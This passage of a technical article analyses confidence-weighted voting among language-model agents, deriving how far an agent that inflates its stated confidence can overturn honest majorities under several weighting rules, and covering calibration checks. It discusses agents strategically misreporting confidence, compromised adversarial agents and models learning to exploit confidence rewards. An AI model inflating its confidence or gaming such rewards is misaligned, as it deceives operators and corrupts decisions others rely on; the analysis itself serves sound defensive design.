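# Confidence inflation in confidence-weighted voting among language-model agents

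## Confidence-weighted voting and the problem of overclaiming

Confidence-weighted voting combines several answers to one question into a single answer. Each voter submits an answer and states how sure it is, and the surer voters count for more. Since at least 2023, researchers have run such votes among agents, which are language models (the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT), each with its own prompt and perhaps its own tools.

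Confidence-weighted voting is vulnerable to overclaiming because each agent supplies the confidence score that sets its own weight. An agent gains influence over the result by claiming more certainty than it has. Even an honest agent can have too much or too little influence if it misjudges its own reliability.

### Why a plain majority vote wastes information

Designers put one question to several agents because different agents tend to make different mistakes. The system must then combine their answers into one. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, found that most systems do this by majority vote, by a judge (one agent with the power to decide) or by consensus, where discussion continues until no agent disagrees.

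The Condorcet jury theorem, which *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) outlines among its antecedents, supports majority voting. If voters err independently and each is right more than half the time on a question with two answers, their majority can be more accurate than the best of them. Three such agents, each right 60% of the time, produce a correct majority 64.8% of the time, and five do so 68.3% of the time.

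Counting votes equally works when the agents are equally accurate. But if one agent is right on 90% of questions, the other two are right on 60%, and their errors are independent, the majority is right on 79.2%, which is worse than using the strongest agent alone. On 14.4% of questions the two weaker agents overrule the strongest when it is right, and on only 3.6% do they overrule it when it is wrong. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proved more generally that, when agents err independently, an equal count is the best rule if they are all equally accurate, and otherwise the best rule gives the more accurate agents more weight.

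Independence is a strong assumption here. Agents that run on the same model, or that have read one another's answers, can make the same mistakes. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that any number of perfectly correlated votes provide only as much evidence as one vote. Weighting votes by confidence does not correct for this correlation.

### Stated confidence as a weight

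Weighting agents by accuracy requires measuring it on many questions with known answers, which Ai and colleagues stress are costly to collect. Overall accuracy also misses differences on the question at hand. Two agents may both be right 75% of the time overall, while one has recalled the answer to this question and the other is guessing.

Stated confidence (also called verbalized confidence) offers a cheap way round both problems. It is the probability or score that an agent writes down for its own answer, and getting it takes one more line in the prompt. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *RECONCILE*, built an early system that used such numbers, after a correction, as voting weights. Lin and colleagues write the general rule as

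$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \sum_j w(c_j)\,\mathbf{1}[v_j = y]$$

where $v_j$ is the answer of agent $j$, $c_j$ its stated confidence and $w$ the weighting rule, the function that turns a confidence into a voting weight. In words: for each answer, add up the weights of the agents that gave it, and pick the answer with the largest total. The simplest weighting rule uses the confidence itself as the weight. *MARGIN* (2026), a recent system for coordinating several models, does this with confidences that it first corrects.

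Some evidence suggests that raw confidence scores are useful for weighting votes. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) sampled 16 answers per question from one small OpenAI model on eight classification tasks. Weighting the answers by a confidence score from 0 to 10 beat both a plain majority vote and weighting by three verbal levels such as "Uncertain". The paper interprets this as a sign that higher scores tend to go with better answers, but does not conclude that the scores were accurate as probabilities. The answers also came from a single model, a less adversarial setting than a vote among competing agents.

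### One number that overturns a vote

Suppose four agents answer the same question. Two choose answer A, with stated confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and two choose answer B, with 0.5 and 0.6. A plain count gives a tie, but summing the confidences gives A a 1.4 to 1.1 win.

Now the second B agent writes 1.0 in place of 0.6, and nothing else changes. B wins by 1.5 to 1.4.

Suppose that A and B are the only possible answers and initially equally likely, that the agents err independently, and that the first set of numbers was accurate. We can then multiply the agents' odds. The A agents contribute odds of 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 in favour of A, and the B agents contribute 1 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 against it, which leaves 4 to 1 for A. One false number therefore changed the group's answer from one with an 80% chance of being right to one with a 20% chance.

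Overclaiming changes the result only when the claim is high enough. Any claim below 0.9 from the second B agent leaves the result as it was, a claim of 0.9 produces a tie, and a higher claim makes B win. The A agents can also overclaim. If the second B agent claims 1.0 and the first A agent raises its claim from 0.8 to 1.0, A wins again by 1.6 to 1.5. If all four agents claim 1.0, the totals are 2 and 2, the same tie as in the unweighted vote that the confidences were meant to improve on.

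All of this holds whether the second B agent wrote 1.0 to win the vote or because it was certain of its answer.

### Overconfidence and confidence inflation

An agent is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers to which it assigns 0.7 are correct. Lin and colleagues note that an agent can be perfectly calibrated by assigning every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy, but its confidence then does not help identify which answers to trust. A useful voter must be calibrated and also assign higher confidence to better answers.

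A model is overconfident when it mistakenly states a confidence higher than its actual accuracy. This is common in language models, and some of the causes are unrelated to voting. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) collects earlier findings that post-training, in which developers tune a model towards answers that people rate highly, damages the model's earlier calibration. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the effect to a small set of internal components that raise the stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Intervening on only the ten most influential components improved calibration a good deal.

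Confidence inflation is stating more confidence than one has in order to gain weight or be selected. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separate it from overconfidence by giving each agent two numbers: a private belief $q$ that its answer is right, and the report $r$ that it submits. If $a$ is the agent's actual accuracy, the visible error splits into two parts:

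$$r - a = (r - q) + (q - a)$$

Overclaiming can combine misreporting, where an agent states more confidence than it has, and honest misjudgement, where it is more confident than its accuracy justifies. Whoever runs the vote sees only the sum of the two. For example, an agent that is right 60% of the time and always writes 0.9 may believe 0.9, or it may believe 0.6 and write 0.9 to win. A log of its past answers would be identical in both cases.

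Honest overconfidence and confidence inflation need different remedies. For an honest agent, it is enough to learn from past answers that its 0.9 means 0.6 and correct the number (recalibration). This tends to work because honest overconfidence often leaves the order of the numbers intact. In the tests reported in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), for instance, agents' confidence was consistently higher than their success rate but still useful for ranking. An agent that inflates its confidence has a reason to counteract the correction. If its 0.9 now counts as 0.6, it can write 0.99. It may also write the same high number for answers it believes at 0.6 and at 0.9, in which case no correction can distinguish them. The remedy for inflation therefore has to change what the agent gains from the number it reports.

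A language model's belief $q$ cannot be observed directly, so Zhou and colleagues used a confidence recorded before any reward was introduced as a proxy. This suggests a working test to distinguish overconfidence from inflation. An agent that reports 0.9 with or without a stake is overconfident, while one that reports 0.6 without a stake and 0.9 with one is inflating. The test fails if training has rewarded a model for overclaiming everywhere, because the model will then overclaim even without a stake and its inflation will look like honest error.

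### Four kinds of member

Four kinds of voter matter for judging a confidence-weighted vote. The first three in this table are each right on 60% of questions like the one being voted on.

| Member | Belief in its own answer | Stated confidence | Answer it submits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and calibrated | 0.6 | 0.6 | The one it judges best |
| Honest and miscalibrated | 0.9 | 0.9 | The one it judges best |
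| Inflator | 0.6 | 1.0 | The one it judges best |
| Adversary | Beside the point | Whatever will carry the vote | A wrong one, on purpose |

Agents can be underconfident as well as overconfident. If the first A agent in the example above had written 0.5 for an answer that warranted 0.8, A's total would have fallen to 1.1 and the vote would have ended in a tie, even though no agent had misreported its confidence.

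The inflator and the adversary can submit the same confidence score but need different treatment. The inflator's answer is sincere and carries real evidence, so the designer wants to keep its vote and reduce its weight to match its accuracy. Its inflation even helps when its answer is right. The right weight for the adversary is zero, and a more truthful score would not correct its answer. Much of the theory covers only the inflator. Zhou and colleagues, for example, fix each agent's answer before asking for its confidence, and they leave agents that choose their answers strategically to future work.

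### Where an incentive to inflate could come from

Voting alone gives a language model no obvious incentive to win. An incentive could come from four sources, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The first pressure toward overclaiming comes from post-training, where reward models stand in for human raters and give low scores to expressions of doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average reward scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements with added expressions of certainty and −1.86 for hedged ones. The human raters in that work did not favor expressions of certainty, but they did mark down uncertainty. Every reward model tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) scored high-confidence responses higher, by varying margins. This pressure is well documented, but it most plausibly produces a general habit of sounding sure, which counts as overconfidence.

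Inflation proper would require training that rewards a model for being chosen over a rival. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this kind of training on two small open models, which wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. They trained each model on the messages the audience preferred, and harmful content rose in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The levels were often low (misrepresentation in one model's sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43% under one training method), and in the tenth comparison disinformation fell. The experiment measured false claims about products and events, not probabilities, so applying the result to inflated confidence in a vote is an inference, though I expect the direction to hold.

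Training a model on its stated confidence may not prevent overclaiming. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested rewards for both accuracy and calibration. When the rewards were poorly designed, models learned to exploit the confidence part, which lowered their accuracy, mostly on harder questions.

The second source is an owner who profits when the agent is selected. Zhou and colleagues suggest that selection might bring exposure, traffic, credit that steers later queries to the same agent, or influence on the decision. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model an agent that collects a fee whenever a user hands it a task, whether or not it succeeds, and show that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of their two-round game. If the user assumed that strategic agents report honestly, she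 would attribute any failure after a confident claim to bad luck, so the agent could bluff without penalty and would do so. The game has one agent and one user rather than a panel, and the fee is an assumption of the model. Owners of competing agents would probably have a similar incentive, but neither work documents a commercial agent that inflated its confidence for money.

Instructions are the third source, and the one with the most direct evidence. A prompt can offer an agent a reward for having its answer selected, or simply tell it to win. Zhou and colleagues and Arghal and colleagues each gave language models incentives of this kind, and stated confidence rose in both cases. An operator could also raise confidence by accident with a prompt that urges an agent to be persuasive or to defend its answer, though this is a guess.

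The last source is compromise. An outsider who gains control of an agent's prompt or tools can make it submit any answer with any confidence score. Such an agent could clearly report 1.0, but how often this would happen in a working vote is speculation. Compromise is also the most likely origin of an adversarial agent. Unlike agents that overclaim for other reasons, a compromised agent need not respond to rewards, so a scheme that rewards honest confidence may not deter it.

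## How much influence a claim of certainty buys under each weighting rule

An agent that falsely reports 0.99 confidence can decide the vote under one weighting rule and leave it unchanged under another, so a designer needs to know how high a single report must be to outweigh the honest agents' votes under each rule.

### Six weighting rules

Let $c_i$ be agent $i$'s stated confidence, $v_i$ its answer, $n_y$ the number of agents that answered $y$, and $\pi_i(y)$ the probability that agent $i$ gives to $y$, whether or not it chose $y$. Each rule scores every answer, and the answer with the highest score wins.

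| Rule | Score of answer $y$ |
|---|---|
| Summed confidence | $\sum_{i:\,v_i=y} c_i$ |
| Log-odds weights (two answers) | $\sum_{i:\,v_i=y} \ln\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}$ |
| Highest average confidence | $\frac{1}{n_y}\sum_{i:\,v_i=y} c_i$ |
| Single most confident agent | $\max_{i:\,v_i=y} c_i$ |
| Linear pool (averaged probabilities) | $\sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y)$, with $\sum_i w_i = 1$ |
| Logarithmic pool (multiplied probabilities) | $\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i}$ |

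The four-agent example above used summed confidence, and *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines confidence-weighted voting the same way. The weights can also start as verbal levels instead of probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* counted "Very confident" as 3, "Moderately confident" as 2 and "Uncertain" as 1.

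The final step of CP-WBFT, the protocol in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break a tie. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object that CP-WBFT implicitly assumes dishonest agents report their confidence honestly. Letting the most confident agent decide is an older idea from psychology. Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, list it among the ways researchers simulate a group's decision without holding a discussion.

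The linear and logarithmic pools use each agent's probability for every answer, not only the one it chose. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to write out probabilities for every option and averaged them with equal weights. An agent's doubt counts under this rule, because an agent that gives 0.6 to A also gives 0.4 to the other answers combined. The logarithmic pool raises each probability to an exponent and multiplies the results. If all the exponents are equal, their size affects the winner's margin but not which answer wins. On a question with two answers, both pools need only the usual stated confidence $c$, because the other answer gets $1-c$.

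### Deriving the log-odds weights

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone votes. Agent $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ whichever answer is correct, and the agents err independently. If A is correct, an agent votes for A with probability $p_i$. If B is correct, it votes for A with probability $1-p_i$. By Bayes' rule, a vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same factor:

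$$\frac{P(A\mid \text{votes})}{P(B\mid \text{votes})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\;\prod_{i:\,v_i=A}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\;\prod_{i:\,v_i=B}\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first fraction on the right equals 1, because the answers started out equally likely. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and A is the more probable answer exactly when

$$\sum_{i:\,v_i=A}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;>\; \sum_{i:\,v_i=B}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

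Weighting each agent's vote by $\ln(p_i/(1-p_i))$, where $p_i$ is the probability that agent $i$ is right, always selects the more probable answer given the votes, so no other way of combining the same votes can be right more often. Nitzan and Paroush published this result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) credits an earlier proof by Shapley from 1979.

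In Shapley and Grofman's example, five voters are right with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. An unweighted majority is right 87.7% of the time, less often than one of the best voters alone, but the weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. The two strong voters decide the weighted vote when they agree, and the majority of the three weak ones decides it when they don't.

An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that does worse gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other answer. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) uses negative weights to get information from persistently wrong agents, but it bases the weights on measured reliability, not on the agents' self-reports. An agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy and not on the group's size or the other members' ability, which Shapley and Grofman call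 counterintuitive. Adding honest agents therefore does not shrink the weight that one extreme confidence claim receives.

Meyen and colleagues replace a voter's accuracy $p_i$ with the confidence $c_i$ that the voter reports on the question at hand. In their illustration, one student is 76% sure that a suspect is innocent and two others are each 51% sure that he is guilty. A majority vote finds him guilty. The log-odds weights are 1.15 for the first student and 0.04 for each of the others, so the weighted vote finds him innocent, with a group confidence of 75%.

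With $K$ possible answers, the derivation needs one more assumption: an agent that errs is equally likely to land on any of the $K-1$ wrong answers. Ai and colleagues arrange this by shuffling the answer labels at random for each question. A vote for the wrong answer $y$ then has probability $(1-p_i)/(K-1)$, and the weight becomes

$$w_i = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,p_i}{1-p_i}$$

For $K=2$, this is the log-odds weight. For larger $K$, the weight is zero when $p_i = 1/K$, the accuracy of a random guess. An agent that is right 40% of the time should get a negative weight on a two-answer question and a weight of 0.69 on a four-answer one.

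### The optimality result needs true probabilities

Every $p_i$ in the derivation is the actual probability that the agent is right. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) states that the log-odds rule is optimal when its inputs are the voters' true competences. When a designer has only estimates from past answers, no rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies (Berend and Kontorovich, *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, 2013). The theorem also gives no guarantee when voters choose the numbers themselves.

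Suppose four honest agents answer A, each stating 0.7 confidence and each right 70% of the time. A fifth agent answers B and states 0.99, but it is right only 60% of the time. The honest agents' weights add up to 3.39 and the fifth agent's weight is 4.60, so B wins. Meyen and colleagues' formula for the group's confidence then gives 77% for B. If the fifth agent's true accuracy replaced its claim, A would win and the probability of B would be 4.8%.

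Log-odds weights are also most sensitive in the range where language models tend to report their confidence. Moving a report from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 0.04 to its weight, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) recorded 24,500 first answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with up to ten options. Stated confidence averaged 99.45 out of 100 on correct answers and 97.20 on incorrect ones, although only 75% of the answers were correct. On a ten-option question, an accuracy of 0.75 justifies a weight of 3.3, but a report of 0.9945 receives 7.4. Under summed confidence, weights of 0.9945 and 0.9720 differ by only about 2%, so the vote is close to an unweighted majority.

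### The smallest report that overturns an honest majority

Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. $m$ honest agents answer A, each stating confidence $p$, where $p$ is above 0.5. One inflator answers B and states confidence $r$. Nobody else votes.

Under summed confidence, A scores $mp$ and B scores $r$, so the inflator needs $r > mp$ to win. Against four opponents at 0.7 it would need more than 2.8, but it can report at most 1.0. Two honest opponents each reporting above 0.5 always outvote a lone inflator.

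Under log-odds weights the inflator needs $\ln\frac{r}{1-r} > m\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or equivalently

$$\frac{r}{1-r} > \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m$$

For $m=4$ and $p=0.7$ the right-hand side is $(7/3)^4$, about 29.6, so any report above about 0.967 wins. The logarithmic pool gives the same threshold, because its product is $p^m(1-r)$ for A and $(1-p)^m r$ for B, and B's is larger exactly when the inequality above holds.

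Ai and colleagues derive this threshold as the point at which one model is so much more accurate than the rest that combining it with them no longer helps. If an unverified confidence report replaces the measured accuracy, the same formula gives the confidence an inflating agent must claim to become a dictator.

Choosing the answer with the highest average confidence offers far less protection. A's average is $p$ however many agents support it, so the inflator wins with any $r > p$. A report of 0.71 beats four or four hundred opponents at 0.7. Following the single most confident agent gives the same threshold when every honest agent reports the same number. When their reports differ, the inflator needs a higher report to beat the most confident agent than to beat the average. Against honest reports of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, a report of 0.71 beats the average, but the inflator must report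 more than 0.9 to be the most confident.

The linear pool adds up everything each agent puts behind each answer. A collects $mp + (1-r)$ and B collects $m(1-p) + r$, before dividing by the number of agents. B wins when

$$r > \tfrac12 + m\left(p-\tfrac12\right)$$

Against four opponents at 0.7, the inflator would need a confidence of 1.3, which is above the maximum of 1, so the honest agents still win under the pool. But the pool is easier to overturn than summed confidence, because any confidence the honest agents don't place in their own answer counts towards the inflator's. Four opponents at 0.6 leave a combined 1.6 on B, the inflator's answer, and the inflator then needs only a little more than 0.9 to win. Under summed confidence the honest agents would still win, with 2.4 against at most 1.0.

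The table gives the thresholds when every honest opponent states 0.7. "None" means that no report up to 1.0 is enough.

| Rule | Inflator wins if | 1 opponent | 2 opponents | 4 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed confidence | $r > mp$ | 0.7 | None | None |
| Linear pool | $r > \frac12 + m(p-\frac12)$ | 0.7 | 0.9 | None |
| Log-odds weights, logarithmic pool | $\frac{r}{1-r} > (\frac{p}{1-p})^m$ | 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.967 |
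| Highest average confidence | $r > p$ | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Single most confident agent | $r >$ highest honest report | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Modest inflation is enough to pass the lower thresholds. In a test on multiple-choice mathematics questions, Arghal and colleagues found that the incentives of their game doubled the gap between an agent's average stated confidence and its accuracy, from 0.096 to 0.192. With that increase of about 0.1, an agent that would honestly state 0.65 would state about 0.75, which beats any number of opponents at 0.7 under the last two rules in the table, but only one opponent under the other rules. Some individual increases could be much larger than the average.

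More possible answers raise the log-odds threshold, because independent honest agents are unlikely to agree on the same wrong answer by chance. The condition becomes

$$\frac{r}{1-r} > (K-1)^{m-1}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^m$$

With four possible answers, the inflator must report a confidence above 0.9987 to outvote four opponents who each report 0.7. With ten, it must report more than 0.99995. If the prompt asks for two decimal places, as Zheng and colleagues' prompt does, 0.99 is no longer enough and the inflator must report 1.00.

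Under log-odds weights, a report of exactly 1.00 always wins unless an opponent also reports 1.00, because its weight, $\ln(1/0)$, is infinite. Meyen and colleagues' convention is to make the group certain too, and to discard both votes if two voters are certain of opposite answers. An adversary can therefore also use a false 1.00 to cancel the vote of an honest agent that really is certain. Most implementations would need to cap reports to avoid the infinity. On a two-answer question, a cap of 0.99 lets one agent outweigh up to five opponents at 0.7, and a cap of 0.999 lets it outweigh up to eight.

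### The effect on accuracy

A threshold does not show how often an inflator changes the outcome, because the honest agents disagree on many questions. Suppose the same five agents answer many two-answer questions. Four are right 70% of the time and always state a confidence of 0.7. The fifth is right 60% of the time. All five err independently. The table shows how often the group is right when the fifth agent honestly states 0.6 and when it always states 0.99.

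| Rule | Fifth agent states 0.6 | Fifth agent states 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted majority | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Summed confidence | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Linear pool | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| Log-odds weights, logarithmic pool | 81.0% | 60.0% |
| Single most confident agent | 70.0% (random choice among the four tied agents) | 60.0% |
| Highest average confidence | 54.1% | 60.0% |

The four honest agents split two against two on 26.5% of questions, split three against one on 48.7%, and are unanimous on the rest. Under every rule that adds up weights, the fifth agent decides the two-against-two splits whatever confidence it reports. Under summed confidence, inflation gains it nothing, because no report lets it and one ally beat three opponents. Under the linear pool, any report above 0.9 is enough to do this, so an inflating fifth agent decides every question on which the honest agents are not unanimous.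 Under log-odds weights, it decides every question, including the unanimous ones, and the group is only as accurate as its weakest member.

The highest-average-confidence rule does worst with honest reports, and inflation improves it. When the fifth agent honestly reports 0.6, it lowers the average for whichever answer it supports. That answer then loses to any answer supported only by agents reporting 0.7, even if there is just one of them. This is a reason to avoid the rule even among trusted agents, at least where the number of supporters carries information, as it does when agents err independently. The 54.1% figure depends on each agent reporting the same confidence on every question. Agents whose confidence varied informatively from question to question would do better.

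### The trade-off between using confidence and limiting it

Summed confidence does best in that table only because no agent in the group was much more accurate than the rest. Suppose instead that the fifth agent is right 95% of the time, the other four are right 60% of the time, and all five report their confidence accurately. Log-odds weighting gives the fifth agent a weight of 2.94 against a combined 1.62 for the others, so it decides every question and the group is right 95% of the time. Under summed confidence, the other agents can outweigh the fifth agent even when one of them sides with it, and the group is right only 80.4% of the time.

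If the fifth agent's claim of 0.95 is false and it is no better than the others, the order reverses. Log-odds weights leave the group at 60% accuracy, while summed confidence raises it to 68.3%. The two rules are equally accurate when an agent that claims 0.95 is right about 73% of the time. Log-odds weights can therefore be worthwhile without perfect calibration, but the claims must be mostly justified. For this group, summed confidence is the safer choice if a designer cannot tell whether a claim of 0.95 corresponds to 90% accuracy or 60%.

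The linear pool falls between the two. On a two-answer question, it is equivalent to a vote with weights $c_i - \tfrac12$, which cannot exceed one half. Berend and Kontorovich study this weight for cases where a designer has very few past answers from which to estimate accuracy, and show that it approximates the log-odds weight for agents with accuracy near 0.5. They note that the resulting rule cannot exploit a single highly competent expert as the optimal rule does. For example, if an agent that is truly right 99.9% of the time disagrees with five honest agents that are each right 60% of the time, the expert has a 99.2% probability of being right. The log-odds rule picks the expert's answer, but the linear pool picks the other answer by 0.500 to 0.499.

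No weighting formula can remove this conflict. A truthful 0.999 should outweigh seventeen independent agents at 0.6, but any rule that gives it that much weight gives the same weight to a false 0.999. Any rule with an upper limit on weight will sometimes overrule an agent that was right to be nearly certain. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the same comparison between log-odds and bounded weights for ordinary voters, and describes log-odds weights as mathematically optimal but potentially problematic in real life. The problem it describes is error in measuring competence, which can occur even when no voter has a reason to lie.

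The value of the extra influence depends on how informative honest confidence is. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* compared models from different training methods whose single answers were almost equally accurate. The model trained to separate correct from incorrect reasoning in its confidence gained consistently more from confidence-weighted voting than the one trained only for correct answers. When honest confidence carries little information, a rule with unlimited weights adds the risk of inflation for little benefit.

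### Ties and close votes

The break-even reports above assume a lone inflator facing honest agents who all back the other answer. When the honest agents disagree, a much lower report is enough, and the additive rules lose most of their advantage. If three honest agents at 0.7 answer A and two at 0.7 answer B, an inflator backing B only has to close a one-vote gap, and any report above 0.7 wins under summed confidence, log-odds weights and the linear pool.

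When honest confidences differ, a small overstatement can change which voters decide the outcome. Take three voters with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, an example that Shapley and Grofman use to show how the best rule changes with competence. With honest log-odds weights, the third voter outweighs the other two together and decides every vote. If the first voter states 0.61 instead of 0.55, the first two together outweigh the third, and the rule becomes a simple majority vote. This lowers the group's accuracy from 70% to 67.3%.

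Coarse scales produce more exact ties than fine ones. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, one "Very confident" agent ties with a "Moderately confident" agent and an "Uncertain" agent that vote the other way. If the system breaks ties at random, an agent that moves up one level turns its side's even chance of winning into a certain win. On a finer scale, moving up one level still decides a vote that is nearly tied.

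Wang and colleagues prove a bound for linear pools with equal weights. If one of $n$ agents changes its probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$ on any answer, the winner stays the same as long as its lead over the runner-up is larger than $2\varepsilon/n$. A designer can check this condition on every vote. With five agents, no single misreport can overturn a lead above 0.4. The bound assumes that the other agents' probabilities stay the same, so it does not cover agents that read an inflated claim during a debate and change their own answers.

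Honest agents' support can also be split among equivalent answers. In its code-writing experiments, *MARGIN* counts two programs as the same answer only if their text matches almost exactly, including the spaces. If four honest agents wrote working programs that differed in a variable name, the vote would treat them as four separate answers with one supporter each. Under summed confidence, an inflator with a faulty program could then win with any report above 0.7, because the honest agents' support would not be added together as it was in the table.

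Correcting for shared errors can also make it easier for an inflator to outvote the other agents. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters with correlated judgements into blocs, finding the best decision within each bloc, and weighting each bloc as if it were one voter. This is sensible for four agents that run on the same model and make the same mistakes. But if their answers are fully dependent, the bloc is only as accurate as one of them. An inflator on a different model then faces one opponent at 0.7 instead of four, and its break-even report under log-odds weights drops from 0.967 to 0.7.

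## Collecting confidence from honest agents and checking it

The thresholds above assume that honest agents report accurate confidences. Real agents often report very inaccurate ones even with no incentive to mislead, and the size of the error depends partly on how the designer collects them.

### Five ways to obtain a confidence

| Method | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A number in the answer | Text in and out | Reports crowd near the maximum |
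| A verbal scale | Text in and out | The words have no fixed numerical value |
| A probability for every option | Text in and out, and a closed list of options | Unsuited to open-ended questions |
| Agreement among repeated samples | Text in and out, at several times the cost | A consistent mistake looks like certainty |
| Token probabilities | The model's weights, or a service that returns the probabilities | They measure how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is right |

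Asking agents for a number is the easiest method. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) ran teams of ten copies of one small model and told each copy to finish with its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. *Multiagent Protocols with Aggregated Confidence Signals* (Elahi and Di Eugenio, 2026) asked in a separate prompt after the model had answered, and averaged three ratings. The prompt described 0 as guessing randomly and 10 as almost certain. The scale matters when votes are weighted by log-odds. If ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 10, an agent that is right 97% of the time must choose between 9, which gives a weight of 2.2, and 10, which gives an infinite weight.

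With a verbal scale, the designer has to choose a weight for each phrase, and two models may use "very confident" for answers with quite different accuracy rates. In the classification tests described earlier, scores from 0 to 10 worked better as weights than three verbal levels.

Asking an agent for a probability for every option gives more information than asking only for its confidence in its answer. Suppose an agent gives its answer 0.5. It might give a rival option 0.45, or it might spread the remaining 0.5 thinly over nine others, and only the full distribution distinguishes these cases. The linear and logarithmic pools both use the full distribution.

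The designer measures agreement by asking the model the same question several times and taking the share of replies that give the most common answer. If seven replies out of ten are B, the confidence in B is 0.7. This number depends on the temperature, which the designer sets to control how random the replies are. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, the consensus among ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 58.4% to 49.5% on GSM-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems with unusually large numbers. Agreement can also be much higher than accuracy. On MMLU-Hard, a set of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic, consensus at temperature 0.4 was 87.2%, but a single copy was right only 57.3% of the time. On about a quarter of those questions, none of the ten copies was right.

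Token probabilities are the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. Elahi and Di Eugenio averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens of the answer, so that long answers would not look less certain than short ones. They then subtracted the log-probability that the model gives the same answer when the prompt contains no real question, so that a model that tends to favour the label "true" would not look confident whenever it answered "true". With access to the weights, a designer can also train a detector on the model's internal states and use its output instead of the model's stated confidence.

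Elahi and Di Eugenio compared stated confidence with token probability on five benchmarks. Stated confidence usually led to more accurate team answers, but neither was clearly better. After agents had read each other's reasoning, token probabilities rose in nearly every case where the agents converged, including those where an agent abandoned a right answer for a wrong one. Stated confidence changed less, and its changes were more closely related to whether the answer was right. I would therefore avoid token probabilities in a vote that follows a discussion, or record them before the discussion starts.

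### Checking calibration on ten answers

To check calibration, the designer needs questions with known answers. Suppose an agent answers ten of them and gets six right. It states a confidence of 0.9 on five answers, 0.6 on three and 0.5 on two.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
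| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Each row is a bin. When the reports are more varied, a bin covers a range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and the designer compares the average confidence in the bin with the accuracy there. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the size of these gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert a_k - c_k\rvert$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of answers in bin $k$, $a_k$ their accuracy and $c_k$ their average stated confidence. The example gives $0.5\times0.30 + 0.3\times0.067 + 0 = 0.17$. The agent's average confidence, 0.73, is only 0.13 above its accuracy, because slight underconfidence in the middle bin offsets some of the overconfidence in the top bin.

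The Brier score needs no bins. It averages the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome:

$$\frac{3(0.1)^2 + 2(0.9)^2 + 2(0.4)^2 + 1(0.6)^2 + 2(0.5)^2}{10} = 0.283$$

An agent that always wrote 0.5 would score 0.25, which is better. More than half of this agent's score comes from the two wrong answers it gave with 0.9 confidence.

Ten answers are far too few for a reliable check. A calibrated agent that states 0.9 five times will get three or fewer of those answers right about 8% of the time. ECE is also biased upwards in small samples, because chance gaps in either direction count as error. An agent that states 0.7 and has a true accuracy of 70% still has an expected ECE of about 0.11 when each bin holds ten answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna put the margin of error on a measured accuracy at up to 9.8 percentage points with 100 questions and 3 points with about 1,000.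 Each bin needs a sample of roughly this size, and bins for rarely used confidences fill slowly.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

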